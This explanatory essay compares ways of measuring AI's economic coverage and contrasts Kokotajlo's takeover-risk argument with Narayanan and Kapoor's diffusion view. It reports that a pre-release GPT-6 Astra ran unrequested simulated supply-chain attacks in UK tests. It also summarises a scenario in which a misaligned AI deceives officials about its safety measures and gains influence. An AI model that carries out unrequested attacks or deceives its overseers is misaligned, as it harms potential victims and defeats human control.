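The theoretical figure comes from ratings that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023). A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if the model would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. Halving the time is a much lower standard than doing the task. If a language model alone halved the time for every task in a job, the job would score 100%, but a person would still have to work half the hours. The ratings also reflect the models of early 2023.

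For the observed figure, Anthropic counts a feasible task as covered once Claude's traffic includes enough work-related use for that task. Use that automates the task gets full weight, and use that assists a person gets half. The scores are averages over tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each.

Coverage of a third of computing tasks therefore doesn't mean that AI does a third of computing work. If a small minority of programmers automate a task and generate enough traffic, the whole task counts as covered, even though most programmers still do it by hand. So the measure can overstate use, but it can also understate it, because Claude's data doesn't include people who use ChatGPT or Gemini for the same task.

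Anthropic suggests reasons why use falls short of the theoretical figure, including the limits of the models, legal constraints, software requirements and the need for people to check results. For example, the 2023 ratings give the highest score to the task of authorizing drug refills and giving pharmacies the prescription details, but Anthropic has never seen Claude do it. The 61-point gap in computing therefore can't be treated as simply a delay in adoption.

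Neither figure is economic coverage in the strict sense, because neither is weighted by pay. Weighting by pay would probably raise the observed figure for the whole economy, because workers in the most exposed quarter earn 47% more on average than the 30% of workers whose jobs have no observed exposure, such as cooks and lifeguards.

In its report for January 2026, Anthropic weighted each job's coverage by how often Claude succeeded, which brings the measure closer to capability. But users choose what to give Claude, and they may avoid tasks they expect it to fail.

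The next report covers a week in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) found that use of its chat service had become more varied by then. According to The Decoder, the ten most common tasks made up 19% of traffic, down from 24% three months earlier, and coding was still the largest use at 35%. These figures are shares of Claude use, so if everyone used Claude twice as much for the same things, they would stay the same while AI's share of the economy's work went up.

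Researchers can also ask workers what AI can do. Anthropic (2026) asked about 9,700 regular Claude users how much of their work AI could do entirely on its own. Over a third expected it to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year. About 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers, so their answers don't represent the workforce. The answers are also opinions about capability, from people who may know their jobs well but rarely test AI on all their tasks.

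### Counting firms and workers

The US Census Bureau asks firms about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and the economist Alex Tabarrok in *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026.

A firm counts as an AI user whether it uses AI to polish a few emails or to run its whole customer service department. If the 22% of firms using AI each gave it 5% of their work, and these firms were similar in size to the rest, AI would do 1.1% of all work. That 5% could grow to 50% while the share of firms stayed at 22%, and the measure would not show the change.

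Surveys of workers give higher numbers. The revised version of *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski and Lee, 2025) uses a survey that covers 143 occupations well enough to compare them. On average, 45% of workers in an occupation said they used generative AI at work, and the share ranged from 5% to 87% across occupations. The 22% and the 45% can both be right, because large firms are more likely to have at least one user and employ far more people than small ones, and because some employees use AI without their managers knowing.

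### Asking language models about permission

Dominski and Lee built a score that tries to allow for permission. In the revised version, they took 19,281 tasks from O\*NET, had a language model split them into about 99,000 smaller steps, and had three models rate every step on three questions:

- A: what percentage of the time could AI save?
- B: could AI complete the step alone to a professional standard?
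- C: do people keep an advantage over AI?

People keep an advantage if they do the step better, if laws or institutions require a human, or if the result loses its value when AI produces it. Combining the ratings gives a task's exposure:

exposure = (A + B + (100 − C)) / 3

One of the tasks is preparing a tax return. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 judged that today's AI agents could complete four of its six steps alone, from gathering documents to reviewing the finished return. Those steps take 80% of the preparer's time. Haiku judged that people kept an advantage in talking to the client, which takes 12%, and in authorizing the return, which takes 8%. Its ratings gave the task an exposure of 71.7 out of 100, and the average across all three models was 69.2. But if only a person may authorize a return, the client can't file until a person has done so, even if AI does everything else. The exposure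 score doesn't reflect this because it weights each step by the time it takes, so authorization counts for only 8%.

The models answered A and B twice, once for the technology alone and once after allowing for cost, regulation and how ready a typical employer is. Average exposure to AI agents was 55.4 in the first version and 43.6 in the second. C stayed the same in both, so A and B must have fallen by nearly 18 points on average.

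That drop reflects both permission and diffusion. A hospital that can't afford the software and a hospital that is legally barred from using it both lower the score. Even the version for the technology alone measures more than capability, because C includes legal requirements and customers' preference for a person. Dominski and Lee had the models record which kind of advantage people kept, so researchers could separate the legal reasons from the rest, but the main score combines them.

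The two versions also rank tasks almost identically, with a correlation of 0.97. One might expect a licensing law to affect a few tasks heavily and leave most alone, so the models may have applied a similar discount to nearly every task instead of identifying which ones the law restricts. The models' rankings also agree well with one another, but they all come from language models reading task descriptions. Nobody checked the answers against actual laws or tested an AI on the steps.

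The table compares these measures with the others. Only the Iceberg Index weights its result by pay.

| Measure | What counts | How the parts are weighted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iceberg Index | Skills for which an AI tool exists | By pay | 11.7% of US wages |
| Theoretical exposure | Tasks a language model could speed up twofold | By working time and jobs | 94% in computing |
| Observed exposure | Tasks with enough work use of Claude | By working time and jobs | 33% in computing |
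| Census survey | Firms that report using AI | By number of firms | 22% of firms |
| Dominski and Lee, technology alone | Time saved, completion, lack of human advantage | Every task equal | 55.4 out of 100 |
| Dominski and Lee, with constraints | The same, for a typical employer | Every task equal | 43.6 out of 100 |

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Anthropic never saw Claude handle drug refills, but in January 2026 an agreement between Utah and a company called Doctronic made it legal for Doctronic's AI to renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The agreement covers about 190 common medicines for patients who already take them, and excludes painkillers and drugs for attention disorders, among others. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the AI handled that class alone.

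The agreement presumably didn't change how well the AI could do the task, so a measure of capability should have stayed the same unless the doctors' reviews revealed something new about the system's performance. A measure of permission would have changed only in Utah, and a measure of use would have changed only as patients signed up.

Permission is partly a sign of capability, because regulators often want evidence that a system works before they allow it. They can also withdraw permission if later evidence shows problems. California let the driverless taxi company Cruise charge for rides throughout San Francisco at all hours in August 2023, then suspended its permits that October after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Regulators had learned more about the software, which hadn't suddenly become worse.

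In Utah, AI may now renew a prescription for blood pressure tablets, but it may not start a new prescription or renew one for opioids. O\*NET describes all refills in a single line. Setting permission to 1 for that line in a coverage formula would overstate what AI may do, while setting it to 0 would miss the change.

### Cyber functions that OpenAI holds back

Developers can also refuse permission. GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the most serious in its safety framework. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers can use the model's full cybersecurity abilities. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests.

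The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra without OpenAI's cyber filters. The Next Web reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) that the model completed an attack nobody had asked for in 29.2% of simulated runs. An ordinary customer who tested Astra on security work would see mostly refusals, and might conclude that it had little skill at it.

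Permission for an AI to handle prescriptions is some evidence that it is good at the task. But OpenAI restricted Astra's cyber functions because it judged the model too good at them, so in that case the lack of permission is evidence of capability. Using permission as a proxy for capability therefore requires knowing who set the limit and why.

Pay-weighted coverage would miss most of this even if it measured capability perfectly. Suppose security specialists earn 0.3% of all wages. A model that went from useless at their work to better than all of them would gain 0.3 percentage points of coverage, about what it might gain by learning to handle a common kind of office form. The weight is based on what employers pay people to defend computers, so it leaves out the harm someone could do by attacking them.

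### Why economic output may lag behind danger

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI's development, argued in 2020 that economic statistics are a poor warning of danger from AI. In his essay *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, he objects to forecasters who define advanced AI by how much it speeds up the growth of world GDP. He cares most about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI.

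Kokotajlo argues that faster growth is an effect of AI's capabilities and comes some time after them. A point of no return would also follow from capabilities, possibly different ones, with its own delay. Growth would be a good warning only if the two sets of capabilities arrived close together and took a similar time to have their effects, and he sees no good reason to expect that.

He gives several ways the danger could come first. An AI has to be cheaper than people to replace them across the economy, but a political faction might pay a million dollars a day for one brilliant adviser. New products take time because they need factories, testing and customers, while a political or military takeover might be much faster. Rival governments could keep their best systems secret, so little of what those systems can do would show up in GDP. An AI with bad aims might only have to persuade officials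 that its safety measures work, after which it would benefit from waiting.

In one of his scenarios, an AI has human-level abilities but costs $10,000 per hour of thought. Nobody would use it to replace a $40-an-hour worker, and it would fail Davidson's requirement that automating a task be profitable. It would therefore have almost no economic coverage by any measure that takes cost into account, but it could still be clever enough to do great harm.

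Kokotajlo also cites European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, yet world GDP was still on roughly the path it had followed since antiquity. Growth picked up strongly only around 1850. The example supports the idea that power can shift before output does, though he warns against relying on it heavily. Ships and guns are a loose analogy for AI, and one could pick other periods in which wealth came before power.

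Kokotajlo accepts that growth could speed up years before any point of no return, or at the same time. He shows only that slow growth isn't a reason to feel safe, not that danger will arrive before growth speeds up. The forum post *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* gives another reason not to be reassured by slow growth, based on permission. If governments keep capable AI out of housing and medicine, it may barely affect GDP, though it could still be powerful elsewhere.

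### Why effects on society depend on diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach nearly the opposite conclusion about what to measure. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products, adopting those products, and reorganizing work around them. They argue that the last two steps set the pace of AI's effects on society and take decades. Factory owners needed about 40 years to get the main benefits of electricity because they had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them.

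They also warn that headline counts of users can mislead. One survey found that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In their view, one can also learn little about the economy from exam results or lists of available tools. A good measure would record how much work people hand over to AI and how far they have changed their organizations to suit it.

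Some of the evidence on jobs fits this view. Anthropic found that occupations with ten points more observed exposure had official growth forecasts 0.6 points lower, but found no such relationship for theoretical exposure alone. This suggests that use is a better guide to future changes in employment than a rating of what AI could do, though the link is slight and the forecasts may be wrong. The same study found no clear rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022. Hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds into exposed occupations did fall by about 14%, but this result was only just statistically significant.

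The historical part of the argument is open to challenge, because electricity required new buildings, while a company can give every employee a new AI model in an afternoon. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the company will still be slow to change how it works. That seems right for hospitals and banks, where mistakes have serious consequences and rules are strict, but less clearly right for freelance translation, where clients cut back within months of ChatGPT's release.

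Most of the conflict between Kokotajlo and Narayanan and Kapoor arises because they are asking different questions. Kokotajlo wants to know how long people have left to prevent a disaster, so he needs to know what the most capable systems can do, including systems too expensive, secret or restricted for ordinary use. Narayanan and Kapoor want to know how quickly work and institutions will change, so they need to know what people do with AI. A labour ministry planning for unemployment should track use, and would learn little from a model that almost nobody is allowed to run. An agency deciding whether a new model is safe to release can't wait for figures on use, because there won't be any until after the release.

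Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Kokotajlo about whether an AI can become dangerous without wide deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organizations to give a system important responsibilities only after it has proved reliable in less important ones, so AI would gain power as its use spread, and people would have time to notice problems. Kokotajlo thinks a single expensive system could gain enough influence through persuasion or politics before the economy had changed much. No measure of economic coverage can settle this, because the answer depends on how much an AI can do with the access it has and how carefully the people around it decide what to let it do next.
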